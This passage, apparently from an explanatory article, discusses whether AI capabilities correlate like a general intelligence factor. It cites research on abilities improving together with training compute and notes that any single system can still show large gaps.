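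Some evidence suggests that they go too far. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones, which is why psychologists came to believe in a general factor of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found that many abilities of AI systems also improve together as developers use more computing power in training. If this pattern holds, a model's strong result on one task is some evidence that it will do well on others, even without a single true scale. But any one system can still have a large gap, even if abilities correlate across many systems, just as a blind person can score well above average on reasoning and zero on tests that use pictures.
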